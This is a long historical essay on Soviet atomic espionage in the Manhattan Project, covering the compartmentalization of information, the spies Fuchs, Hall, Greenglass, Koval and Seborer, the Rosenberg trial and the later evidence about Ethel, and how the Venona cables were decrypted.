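Groves also made a serious argument that compartments improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components of the project. Most of the project's workers had jobs more like an Oak Ridge pipefitter's than like Feynman's, and a pipefitter lost little by not hearing a lecture on implosion. Even James Franck, a physicist who disliked the policy, said in September 1945 that the Army officers "had to be" unrelenting about secrecy,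 though he added that the project had lost talent, manpower and precious time because of it.

Compartments therefore did much more harm where people were still looking for answers than where they were following a settled procedure. Oppenheimer's exception made sense because Groves put speed first, but it meant that one scientist at Los Alamos could learn most of the bomb's design.

### How far the compartments limited the spies

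Groves's agents missed the spies at Los Alamos, but compartmentalization can limit what an undetected spy is able to pass on. The cases of five insiders with very different jobs show how well this worked.

| Insider | Job | What limited him | What his job opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist | Groves's ban on discussing plant engineering and production schedules | Uranium separation in New York, then the implosion design at Los Alamos |
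| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | The same ban, and his narrower duties | Experiments on implosion, and the scientists' freer exchange |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | No place at the colloquium and little training in physics | Parts that scientists ordered from the workshop |
| George Koval | Army technician in radiation safety | No known posting to Los Alamos | Many buildings at Oak Ridge, then the polonium work at Dayton |
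| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical engineer | Probably the same limits on non-staff as Greenglass | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos |

Compartmentalization worked best against Greenglass, who saw pieces of the bomb and had to guess at much of the rest. It did far less against Fuchs and Hall, because both physicists worked on implosion itself. Even a strict need-to-know rule would have given them a large part of what the Soviets most wanted. Oppenheimer's exception mostly widened the range of what they could learn. Information also leaked between sites. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the history of the atomic spies, cites a decrypted Soviet cable of May 1945 in which Hall, at Los Alamos, is the source of information on separating uranium isotopes.

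Koval was a different kind of spy, because Soviet intelligence had trained him before he joined the project. He was born in Sioux City, Iowa, and his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. He studied chemistry in Moscow, where Soviet military intelligence recruited him, and returned to the United States in 1940. The Army drafted him in 1943, sent him to college in New York for technical training and assigned him to Oak Ridge in 1944. It evidently either did not discover that he had spent eight years in the Soviet Union or did not act on it.

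At Oak Ridge, Koval worked in health physics, measuring radiation and protecting people from it. The job requires entering many buildings and knowing what radioactive material each one holds. Restricting such a worker to one compartment is hard and, as the uranium solutions had shown, dangerous.

In 1945 the Army moved Koval to Dayton, Ohio, where chemists purified polonium for the bomb's initiator. This small device at the center of the bomb releases neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. The reactor at Oak Ridge produced some of the material that Dayton purified, so Koval had now seen two stages of the same secret process.

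Koval returned to the Soviet Union in 1948 and remained almost unknown until Vladimir Putin posthumously made him a Hero of Russia. Walton (2023), in *How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia*, reports the Russian defense ministry's statement that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb followed specifications Koval had provided. This claim needs some caution because the ministry made it while celebrating him as a hero. Fuchs had also described the initiator to the Soviets, and it was designed at Los Alamos, where Koval is not known to have worked. Koval's access makes it quite believable that he helped with the polonium, but it's much less clear that the Soviets depended on him for the device.

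Even less evidence survives about Seborer. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him publicly in 2019, working from FBI files on informants inside the American Communist Party. The Army sent Seborer, an electrical engineer from New York, to Oak Ridge and then, in late 1944, to Los Alamos, where he stayed until 1946. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that his group had worked on the circuits that fired the implosion bomb's explosives.

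In 1951 Seborer left the United States with members of his family and settled in the Soviet bloc. He lived in Moscow until his death in 2015. An FBI informant heard in the 1950s that he had given the Soviets the "formula" for the bomb, but no public document shows what he handed over. The firing circuits had to set off all the explosives at almost exactly the same moment, so even a technician who knew only that subsystem could have told the Soviets something valuable.

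The Army was short of technically trained soldiers, so it moved Koval and Seborer between sites as it needed them. Fuchs also moved, from work on uranium separation in New York to the bomb laboratory. Groves controlled which papers and visitors passed between sites, but people who transferred took what they knew with them.

### What reached Moscow

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes this estimate from a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who had copied notes from the service's archives. The number of pages is a poor measure of their value, since one good description of implosion could be more useful than a thousand pages of routine reports. But a spy needs that many pages to pass on the detailed engineering of a plant, which is much harder to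 summarize than a bomb design.

Fuchs and Hall both gave the Soviets the implosion design and information on separating uranium. Russell McNutt, an engineer, provided plans for a plant at Oak Ridge. Alan Nunn May, the British physicist who went to prison in 1946, described a Canadian reactor and handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

Having two sources for the bomb design mattered a great deal because a single document might contain mistakes, or the FBI might have planted it to mislead Soviet scientists. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, so where their accounts agreed, Moscow could be fairly sure both were describing a real bomb. The leaders of the Soviet program had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed. They copied the American plutonium design for that test instead of using a new one of their own.

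The implosion design also helped the Soviets work around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. The ore was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor, but a plutonium bomb required implosion because plutonium does not work in a gun-type design. By giving away the implosion design, the spies made Western control of ore much less effective.

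### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a standard account of the Soviet program, the historian David Holloway judged that the country could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By his estimate, espionage saved two or three years.

The next Soviet design gives Holloway's estimate some support. In September 1951 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy, so their physicists could clearly do more than reproduce what Fuchs had given them. But this doesn't settle the question, because by then they had learned from building and testing the American design.

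Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the spying saved much time. Soviet scientists could not trust stolen figures without checking them, since a mistake might ruin the test, so they had to repeat measurements and calculations. Gordin argues that this may have taken about as long as the theft had saved. In his view, the spying instead reduced uncertainty. Stalin wanted to follow the American path closely because he thought it would be the fastest and most reliable, and the stolen material helped his scientists do so.

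The dispute depends partly on whether checking an answer is quicker than finding one. It usually is, because someone checking a known answer can skip the failed attempts. Los Alamos spent more than a year on a gun-type plutonium bomb before finding out in 1944 that it could not work. The Soviets were able to skip that work, which supports Holloway's view.

But the Soviets also had the implosion design by the middle of 1945 and did not test it for another four years. For most of that time they lacked the plutonium, because their first production reactor did not start up until June 1948, about fourteen months before the test. A stolen bomb design can't speed up plutonium production, so most of the time saved must have come from choosing the right production route early and making fewer mistakes along it. Holloway's three years therefore looks like an upper limit. A saving of a year or so seems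 easier to defend, though we can't know how long the program would have taken without spies.

Even a short gain in time could have mattered. If the Soviets had first tested a bomb in 1951, they would not have had one when the Korean War began in June 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly argues that the spying probably sped up the Soviet program only slightly, but that this may still have been strategically significant.

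### The Smyth Report and practical know-how

The Soviets also learned a great deal from a book the American government published. Groves had commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an administrative and scientific history of the project. The War Department released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a page from the Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI).

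Ten days earlier, officials had argued about the release in the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Wellerstein notes that members of the British delegation strongly resisted it, and that President Truman made the final decision after the bombings. Groves's side hoped that one official account would make the remaining secrets easier to keep. Journalists and tens of thousands of former employees were going to talk anyway, and they could learn from the report what they were allowed to say. The public also legitimately wanted to know what the government had built. The report became a best seller, partly because the Soviet Union bought an estimated 1,000 or more copies, according to a history that FAS hosts.

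Groves believed the most technical secrets were the ones worth protecting, and the Smyth Report left them out. His critics replied that even an outline would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong." The report showed how large the effort had been and which methods of separating isotopes might work. Readers could also guess from its omissions which methods probably wouldn't.

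The Smyth Report complemented the spying. It contained little about how to build the bomb, but Fuchs and Hall had already supplied that information. Soviet intelligence could show its stolen papers to only a few trusted people without endangering its sources, while anyone could read the report. Gordin describes it as a "primer in nuclear engineering" for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet program drafted. Spies therefore don't account for everything the Soviets learned from America.

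Neither source could supply all of the project's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. Oppenheimer (1946) wrote in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that American knowledge ranged from pure theory to "the intimate practical details of know-how," and that passing on any part of it could speed up a rival. A description of a reactor can help readers avoid some bad ideas, but the people who build one still have to learn how to make pure enough materials, stop leaks and recognize when an instrument is wrong.

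A spy who has done such work can take some of this know-how with him, and Koval and Seborer both ended up in the Soviet Union. But the Soviets did not fully trust people who had lived so long in America, which limited the two men's usefulness. Koval, who had worked inside two American atomic plants, spent most of his later career teaching chemistry in Moscow.

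## The Rosenberg–Greenglass network and its prosecution

David Greenglass, the Army machinist who saw only pieces of the bomb, began spying for the Soviet Union through his family. His older sister Ethel had married Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer who ran a spy ring recruited mostly from his college friends. Rosenberg could trust recruits he knew personally, but those ties also helped the FBI trace the ring once one member began to talk.

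### Julius Rosenberg's engineers

Rosenberg led a Young Communist League chapter while studying electrical engineering at the City College of New York. In September 1940 he joined the Signal Corps, which developed the Army's radar and radio equipment, and became an inspector in weapons plants. According to *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005), Rosenberg and his friend Joel Barr began passing technology to the Soviets in 1941. Alexander Feklisov, a Soviet officer who later handled Rosenberg, dated the recruitment to 1942. Barr brought in another engineer, Alfred Sarant, and Rosenberg brought in Morton Sobell and William Perl.

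These men held junior jobs that gave them unusually wide access. The Army compartmentalized weapon design, but Barr and Sarant worked out how to mass-produce the weapons for Western Electric, a major Signal Corps supplier, and so needed to know every component. The company also encouraged its manufacturing engineers to study other projects. A former supervisor told the FBI that Barr's department had "complete freedom of the plant."

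The Army and the FBI had several chances to stop the ring:

- In spring 1941 the FBI gave the Army a file on Rosenberg. It showed that Ethel had signed a Communist candidate's nominating petition and that the couple had shared an apartment with open party members. The Army tried to fire him, but he persuaded a review panel that he had no Communist sympathies.
- The Signal Corps fired Barr as a Communist in February 1942. Western Electric hired him within a month without checking his claim that he had resigned.
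- In March 1944 the FBI obtained party membership records naming Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant. The Army took eleven months to fire Rosenberg, and Emerson Radio, a military contractor, hired him almost immediately.
- Barr gave Rosenberg as a reference when he applied to another contractor in 1946. FBI agents later interviewed his two other references but ignored Rosenberg.

Usdin argues that the agencies failed because they thought of Communists as possible subversives and did not imagine that American engineers might be spying for Moscow. MI5's officers had made much the same mistake with Fuchs.

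### Did the electronics matter more than the bomb?

Usdin also argues that the dispute over Rosenberg's atomic secrets has obscured how much more valuable his ring's information on conventional weapons was. By Feklisov's count, the ring delivered over 20,000 pages of technical documents, plus a 12,000-page design manual for the P-80, an early American jet fighter. At Christmas 1944, Rosenberg gave Feklisov a complete proximity fuse, which detonates a shell near its target. Barr supplied blueprints for the SCR-584 radar, and the Soviets began mass-producing copies in 1949.

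The page counts come from Feklisov's memoir, and a retired spymaster has reason to praise his own agents. But the decrypted cables confirm some of the deliveries, including seventeen drawings of another radar, and the Soviet copies are hard to explain without espionage. Sobell denied for decades that he was a spy. When he first confessed in 2008, he claimed he had not harmed American security, but in December 2010 he told Usdin about a much larger operation, according to the Hudson Institute.

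Usdin's comparison is convincing for Rosenberg's ring, because Fuchs and Hall had already given Moscow better information on the bomb. Rosenberg's most useful atomic source may have been Russell McNutt, rather than his brother-in-law. McNutt, an engineer Rosenberg recruited in 1944, supplied plans for a plant at Oak Ridge.

### A brother-in-law at Los Alamos

Greenglass was assigned to the Manhattan Project by luck in July 1944. He and his wife, Ruth, had joined the Young Communist League shortly before he entered the Army in 1943. After a brief stay at Oak Ridge, the Army sent him to a workshop at Los Alamos. To get his clearance, he hid or left out his Communist associations, and friends wrote him glowing references. The Army had held a file on his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, since 1941.

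Soviet intelligence recruited David through Ruth. Julius recommended her that September, at first because her apartment could serve as a safe place for photography. In November she visited David in Albuquerque and asked him on Julius's behalf to spy, and he agreed. Having his wife ask in person protected the ring because the Army was reading Los Alamos mail and a stranger asking questions near the site would have attracted attention.

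In June 1945 Harry Gold, who was also Fuchs's courier, visited the Greenglasses' apartment in Albuquerque. Witnesses at the trial testified that he and the couple recognized each other by matching two pieces cut from a Jell-O box. Greenglass gave Gold sketches of the molds used to shape the bomb's explosive lenses, the charges that direct the blast inward. Using Gold as the courier for both Fuchs and the Greenglasses was a serious mistake in Soviet security, because his arrest could expose two groups that otherwise had no contact.

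Greenglass could describe the parts his workshop made and repeat what he had overheard about their purpose, but he could not supply the calculations behind them or reliably explain how the whole bomb worked. He also gave Julius a rough cross-section of the implosion bomb while on leave in New York that September. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had worked at Los Alamos, later called it a crude, childlike sketch of little value. A judge in the 1970s found that it still revealed the basic principle of implosion.

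Both could be right. No one could have built a bomb from the sketch, but it could have helped Moscow confirm what Fuchs and Hall had reported. In 1954 General Groves told a closed hearing that the information in the Rosenberg case was "of minor value." He asked officials to keep the remark secret because he still thought the couple had deserved to die, and the government did not release it until 2014.

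### How one arrest led to the next

| Person | Arrest in 1950 | What led investigators to them |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | February | Decrypted Soviet cables, then his confession |
| Harry Gold | May 23 | The search for Fuchs's courier |
| David Greenglass | June 15 | Gold's information about Albuquerque |
| Julius Rosenberg | July 17 | Greenglass's confession |
| Ethel Rosenberg | August 11 | The government's wish to put pressure on Julius |
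| Morton Sobell | August | His ties to Julius and flight to Mexico |

Investigators needed each suspect to name the next, and Julius refused. Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote of Ethel that "proceeding against the wife will serve as a lever." The Nation (2025) quotes an FBI memo from the day of Julius's arrest, which reported the Justice Department's view that there was "insufficient evidence" to proceed against her. The FBI arrested her anyway, as she left the courthouse after refusing to answer a grand jury's questions.

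Before the trial, senior officials met privately to discuss the case. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped to break Julius with "the shadow of a death penalty over him." Myles Lane, a prosecutor, admitted that the case against Ethel was "not too strong" but thought it very important to convict her too.

The Greenglasses faced a similar choice and cooperated. They had two small children, and Ruth had taken part in the spying. Prosecutors named her as a conspirator but never indicted her, so she stayed free to look after the children.

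Barr and Sarant escaped. The Soviets moved Barr from Paris to Prague the day after newspapers announced Greenglass's arrest. Sarant slipped away from FBI surveillance after a week of questioning and reached the Soviet bloc through Mexico. Unlike Koval, who ended up teaching chemistry, they became senior figures in the Soviet defense industry. According to Usdin, their team built the first digital computer installed on a Soviet submarine. The United States had already lost the documents they copied, and by letting them escape it also lost their practical skills.

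### The trial and the death sentences

Julius and Ethel Rosenberg and Morton Sobell went on trial in New York on March 6, 1951, charged with conspiracy to commit espionage. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and this charge also required at least one step toward carrying it out. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that the Soviets received anything useful, or that each defendant had personally handled a secret. But a person who merely knows about a conspiracy has not joined it, a distinction that mattered greatly for Ethel.

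The evidence against Julius was the strongest. David and Ruth testified that he had recruited them, taken David's notes and sketch, and urged them to flee after Fuchs's arrest. Gold confirmed the meeting in Albuquerque. The case against Sobell relied on testimony from Max Elitcher, an engineer and former college friend, and on Sobell's flight to Mexico under false names, but neither tied him to the bomb.

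The most damaging evidence against Ethel was both Greenglasses' testimony that she had typed David's notes for the Soviets. The government also had decrypted cables about Julius, but it kept them out of court, as the British had done with Fuchs. The jury therefore had to rely heavily on witnesses who had something to gain from helping the prosecution.

To prosecute the theft of the implosion design, the government had to disclose some of it, so the Atomic Energy Commission declassified the basic idea for the trial. Then the Rosenbergs' lawyer, Emanuel Bloch, unexpectedly asked the judge to seal David Greenglass's testimony about the bomb, hoping to show the jury that his clients cared about national security. The tactic failed, and it probably made a crude sketch look more important than it was.

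The jury convicted all three defendants on March 29. On April 5 Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs to death. He told them that giving the Soviets the bomb "has already caused, in my opinion, the Communist aggression in Korea," with more than 50,000 casualties. Sobell and Gold each received thirty years in prison, and David Greenglass fifteen.

Kaufman's reasoning had two serious flaws. In 1945 the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the Soviets would need about five years to build the bomb. They took four, so Kaufman was wrong to say that they had it years before the best American scientists expected. He also blamed the Rosenbergs for the combined effect of all the atomic spying, although Fuchs, who had been sentenced to fourteen years, and Hall, who was free, had contributed far more.

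The government offered to spare the couple if they confessed and Julius named other spies. They refused, saying they were innocent. William Rogers, then deputy attorney general, later said the government had wanted Ethel's death sentence to make Julius confess, and that "she called our bluff." Albert Einstein, Pope Pius XII and others asked for mercy, as did David Greenglass in a letter to President Eisenhower. Hoover had advised against executing Ethel. Eisenhower refused clemency, and on June 19, 1953, the Rosenbergs died in the electric chair at Sing Sing prison, leaving sons aged ten and six.

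### The evidence against Ethel

Later disclosures have largely destroyed the testimony about Ethel's typing, but they have also produced evidence against her that the jury never heard.

Ruth told a grand jury in August 1950 that she had written down David's information herself. When asked whether Ethel, like Julius, had urged him to stay in the Army so he could keep spying, David answered, "I never spoke to my sister about this at all." In February 1951, shortly before the trial, the couple first said that Ethel had typed David's information. The government released Ruth's testimony in 2008 and David's in July 2015. *New Rosenberg Grand Jury Testimony Released!* (National Security Archive, 2015) describes the court order that required the 2015 release.

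By then David himself had disowned the story. He told Sam Roberts, a New York Times reporter, "I frankly think my wife did the typing, but I don't remember." Roberts interviewed him for about fifty hours, according to The New York Review of Books. In a 2001 television interview, David repeated that he had lied about Ethel to help himself and keep Ruth out of prison. Leonardson (2021), in a review in the CIA's journal, also states that he committed perjury.

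The Wall Street Journal commentary *Grasping at Straws to Try to Exonerate Ethel Rosenberg* replies that David was trying to protect his sister when he spoke to the grand jury, and notes that in the same testimony he placed her at a meeting with Julius and a courier. A wish to protect her could explain why he first left her out, but it doesn't make the typing story any more believable.

The better evidence against Ethel comes from Soviet records. In the fall of 1944 the Soviet intelligence station in New York reported that Julius and Ethel both recommended recruiting Ruth. On November 27 its chief, Leonid Kvasnikov, described Ethel in a cable as politically well developed and devoted. He wrote that she knew about her husband's work and about two other agents, but that she "does not work" because of her delicate health. The Soviets gave cover names to Julius and both Greenglasses, but not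 to Ethel.

More evidence became public in 2009, in Vassiliev's notebooks from the KGB archives. One entry records that Ethel personally knew two Soviet officers and "could be used independently, but she should not be overworked." Another describes a conversation with Ruth in which Ethel urged caution in telling David about Julius's work and said that David should keep quiet about politics for his own safety. Researchers can't check Vassiliev's handwritten copies against the original files, but these entries fit well with the American decrypts.

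Much of the dispute concerns what Kvasnikov meant by "work." Ronald Radosh and Steven Usdin, writing for the Hudson Institute, think he most likely meant that Ethel had no job. Meredith Gardner, the chief codebreaker on the cables, took him to mean espionage. In a handwritten memo dated August 22, 1950, eleven days after her arrest, Gardner wrote that Ethel knew what Julius was doing but, because of poor health, "did not engage in the work herself." The National Security Agency released the memo to her sons in 2024.

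Gardner's reading seems more natural, because Kvasnikov had just used "work" to mean Julius's spying. The KGB entry about not overworking Ethel also connects her health with intelligence work, but it shows that the Soviets considered her a possible agent.

The memo is weaker evidence than the sons suggest. Robert Meeropol told the Associated Press that both the KGB and the NSA had "ended up agreeing that Ethel was not a spy" (carried by ABC News as *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War*). But Gardner was summarizing what the KGB had written, so his memo adds an expert's interpretation, not an independent source. It also doesn't address the cable about recruiting Ruth.

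Harvey Klehr, who helped identify Oscar Seborer as a spy, says that Ethel might not have passed on secrets but was "an active participant in her husband's spy network." In *Despite Fresh Evidence, Ethel Rosenberg Is Still Guilty*, Klehr and Kramer (2024) call the conviction fully justified but the death penalty excessive. A review on Rutgers University's *Ethel Rosenberg* page takes the middle view that she knew about the spying but did not actively assist it.

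If the cable about Ruth is accurate, Ethel did more than know about the spying: she helped recruit a spy. That can be enough to join a conspiracy, and on this evidence she probably did. But the prosecutors won her conviction a different way, with a story that the witnesses had contradicted under oath and that one of them later admitted was false. Klehr and Kramer may be right about what Ethel did, but that doesn't make her trial fair, and nothing found since comes close to justifying her execution.

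### The sons' campaign

The Rosenbergs' sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, who took their adoptive parents' surname, long maintained that Julius and Ethel were both innocent. After Sobell's confession in 2008, they accepted that Julius had spied. They still hold that Ethel took no part and that the government charged her to force a confession from Julius. They want a president to declare her conviction and execution wrongful.

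President Obama left office in 2017 without answering their request. The sons tried again with President Biden after the memo's release, but he also left office without acting, as Michael Meeropol complains in *Shame on President Biden* (WAMC, 2025). Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts apologized to the family on the House floor in February 2025 (Rosenberg Fund for Children, *Rep. Jim McGovern issues Ethel Rosenberg apology on the House floor*, 2025). The apology had no legal effect on the conviction. In April 2026 the brothers were preparing to donate the declassified memo to Boston University, which already held their parents' prison letters (Brown, *BU Libraries Symposium Will Revisit the Julius and Ethel Rosenberg Spy Case*, 2026).

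## Venona, Theodore Hall and finding spies after the fact

The Soviet cables that prosecutors kept out of court in the Fuchs and Rosenberg cases came from Venona, an American and British effort to decrypt Soviet intelligence messages. The US Army began it in February 1943 because Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence had heard rumors of secret peace talks between Germany and the Soviet Union. He hoped Soviet diplomatic telegrams would show whether they were true (Haynes and Klehr, *Venona*, 2017).

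Soviet offices in America sent their telegrams over commercial lines, and the Army had collected copies since 1939. Its codebreakers at Arlington Hall, outside Washington, couldn't read any of them until 1946, after the war had ended. They found nothing about peace talks, but many of the messages were reports from Soviet intelligence officers about their spies.

### How the cables became readable

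A Soviet code clerk encrypted a message in two steps. He looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and replaced it with a four-digit number. Then he added random digits, called the key, from a page of a one-time pad. Clerks had orders to use each page only once. The recipient had a matching pad and subtracted the same digits. If the digits are truly random and no page repeats, nobody can break the result, even with a stolen codebook, because any message of the same length could have produced the numbers in the telegram.

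The Soviets made the mistake while printing the pads. According to a codebreaker's account in *Venona*, a joint CIA and National Security Agency (NSA) volume (Benson and Warner, 1996), the KGB's cryptographic center printed more than 35,000 pages in duplicate over a few months in early 1942 and bound the copies into different pads. Nobody knows why, though Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suspects wartime pressure as the German army approached Moscow. The center distributed the copies so cleverly that none of the clerks noticed.

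Suppose two clerks happen to use copies of the same page. They add digit by digit without carrying, so 7 plus 9 gives 6.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the codebook | 3417 | 6052 |
| Key from the duplicated page | 5829 | 5829 |
| Number in the telegram | 8236 | 1871 |

An analyst sees only the bottom row. Subtracting one telegram from the other, again digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 7465. Subtracting the two codebook numbers, 3417 and 6052, also gives 7465. The key cancels out, so the difference depends only on the codebook numbers.

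Suppose 6052 is a very common number in such messages, and the analyst guesses that it appears here in the second one. Adding it to 7465 gives 3417 for the first message. If 3417 is also common, the guess is probably right, and several such successes in a row make it nearly certain. The analyst can then subtract 3417 from 8236 to recover the key.

Finding the duplicate pages was hard because the copies often had different page numbers and clerks might use them years apart. Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found the first evidence of duplicates in trade telegrams in the fall of 1943. In November 1944 his colleagues discovered that a second group of telegrams, later traced to the KGB, used some of the same pad pages as the trade telegrams.

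A Soviet security precaution may have helped the American codebreakers. In 1944 a White House aide, Lauchlin Currie, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. That May the KGB changed how its clerks told the recipient which pad page to use, and the new method left the page numbers unencrypted.

After removing the key, the analysts had only codebook numbers and no copy of the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed it by inferring each number's meaning from context. In late 1946 he solved the table that clerks used to spell out English names. On December 20 he read a two-year-old cable that listed leading Manhattan Project scientists.

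### How much they read

A declassified internal NSA history, also titled *Venona*, gives figures for the KGB's cables from New York to Moscow. Many of the translations have large gaps.

| Year | Cables sent (1942–1943 estimated) | Translated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 2% |
| 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |

The codebreakers were lucky to have the most success with cables from 1944, when Fuchs was in New York and then Los Alamos, and when Hall and Greenglass began to spy. They read much less traffic from the GRU, the military intelligence service that had sent George Koval. They could read only 1.5 percent of the KGB's 1945 cables from Washington.

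NSA's public history, *Venona Story*, gives a total of about 3,000 translated messages, including traffic from Europe, Latin America and Australia. The internal history lists a little over 2,100 translations, perhaps partly because some early translations combine several messages.

Cover names were harder to solve than the text around them. In the New York KGB traffic, investigators identified 221 and failed to identify 322, or 59 percent. Some of the unidentified names certainly belonged to Soviet officers, and the KGB also gave cover names to people who were not spies, including President Roosevelt, so 322 is not the number of American spies who escaped. Most of the unidentified names appear three times or fewer, which gave investigators little evidence.

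The internal history estimates that the cables refer to about 245 American agents, of whom investigators had identified roughly 145. Haynes and Klehr count 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, nearly 200 of them unidentified. The two counts are fairly close on the number of people identified and differ mostly on how many of the unidentified cover names belonged to American agents.

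### From cover name to person

From October 1948 Gardner worked closely with an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere. Gardner supplied translations, and the FBI compared the details in them with personnel files, travel records and its own investigations. A cable might show that a source had changed jobs, had a wife of a certain age or was about to travel. Together, such details could narrow the search to a few people, even though each one fitted many.

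Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was the first person the FBI arrested on a Venona lead. A January 1945 cable reported that a source called SIMA had moved to the department's headquarters in Washington. Lamphere recalled that the date of Coplon's transfer from New York confirmed the identification.

The search for Fuchs began with a source in the atomic project whom the KGB first called REST and later CHARLES. The KGB sometimes announced new cover names by cable, so analysts could combine what they knew about the old name and the new one. They had several clues:

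- **Work.** In the first half of 1944 REST was in New York and knew about uranium separation. This pointed to the British team there, which included both Fuchs and Peierls.
- **A paper.** One cable quoted a scientific paper that REST had handed over. The FBI found that Fuchs had written it. This was strong evidence, but a spy can also steal a colleague's paper.
- **Travel.** A cable of November 1944 reported that CHARLES had not returned to England and was at "Camp No. 2," the KGB's name for Los Alamos. Fuchs had moved there in August. Peierls had also gone there from New York, so his travels fitted too.
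- **Family.** The KGB had learned about the move from CHARLES's sister, whom he hoped to visit at Christmas. Fuchs's sister lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

By September 1949 the FBI had concluded that the source was Fuchs. The evidence justified questioning him but was still circumstantial.

This method could also lead to mistakes. Benson and Warner wrote that a source called FOGEL, later PERS, was apparently at Los Alamos. Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archives later identified him as Russell McNutt, whose information was about Oak Ridge.

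### Theodore Hall's offer

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. In October 1944, when he was 19 and on leave in New York, he decided to tell the Soviets about Los Alamos. He had no contact in Soviet intelligence, so he and Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, approached Soviet offices in the city. Hall eventually gave a report on the laboratory to Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked with the KGB. Sax took a copy to the Soviet consulate.

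Like Fuchs, Hall had volunteered and needed no payment. Sax carried some of Hall's material from New Mexico, and Lona Cohen, an American courier for the KGB, later took over.

The KGB recorded Hall's reasons at the time, and Vassiliev copied them. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Hall told the Soviets that theirs was the only country anyone could trust with such a terrible weapon. Since nobody could take the weapon away from the other powers, he thought the Soviet Union should know about it and follow its progress. Otherwise the Soviet Union might come to a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail."

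In 1997 Hall gave a written statement to the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel for their book about him, *Bombshell*. He wrote that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war. He admitted he had been wrong about the Soviet state, but said he was not ashamed of what he had done.

Both accounts include the idea that no country should have a monopoly on the bomb. Trust in Stalin's government was central to Hall's explanation in 1944, but he had given it up by 1997. Both accounts need some caution, because in 1944 he was trying to persuade Soviet officers to accept him, and in 1997 he was defending himself after his exposure.

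### Why prosecutors never charged him

Hall should have been much easier to identify than Fuchs, because the New York station gave Hall's and Sax's real names when it reported Hall's offer in November 1944. Later cables called Hall MLAD, from the Russian for "young," and Sax STAR, from the word for "old." Gardner translated the November message in 1949 or 1950, and the FBI soon matched Hall to the later cables.

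In March 1951 FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax separately in Chicago, where Hall had gone to study after the war. Both denied spying. The agents could not show them the cable and had no other evidence strong enough to make either man confess. Lona Cohen, who could have testified against Hall, had already fled. Without the cables the government had no direct evidence, so it never charged Hall. He moved into biological research and settled in England in 1962.

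Benson and Warner think that prosecutors "probably" did not charge Hall because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. But it isn't clear that the cables would have convicted him. In a 1956 memorandum, an FBI official, Alan Belmont, doubted that a court would admit them. Defense lawyers could object that the cables were hearsay, because the Soviet officers who had written and received them would not be available to testify. The codebreakers would also have had to explain how they filled the gaps. This last problem was less serious in Hall's case than in most because his full name was in the text.

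The government usually used the cables to find a suspect, then looked for separate evidence it could show a jury. MI5 got Fuchs to confess without revealing how it knew. Against Greenglass, the FBI had Harry Gold's account of their meeting. In March 1949, agents arrested Coplon while she was with a Soviet official and carrying documents that the FBI had routed through her office as bait.

At Coplon's trial, the FBI's leadership would not let its witnesses mention the cables, so Lamphere testified that suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Juries convicted her at that trial and a second one, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

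Punishment therefore depended much more on whether someone confessed or an accomplice cooperated than on how much damage a spy had done. Greenglass went to prison, while Hall remained free. Haynes and Klehr argue that keeping Hall's spying secret also made Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg look more important than they were, and that Rosenberg might otherwise have received a life sentence. This is plausible, though Judge Kaufman already knew about Fuchs, and that did not make him lenient.

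### What Moscow already knew

The Americans were protecting a secret that the Soviets had largely learned. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist with access to all of Arlington Hall's Soviet work, was a KGB agent. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the names of the atomic scientists in December 1946.

The codebreaking eventually led investigators to Weisband. The FBI matched one cover name to Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed agents to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker. In April 1950 York told them that a man named Weisband had once been his KGB handler. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband in May. He denied everything, and the government never prosecuted him for espionage, but he served a year for contempt after failing to appear before a grand jury.

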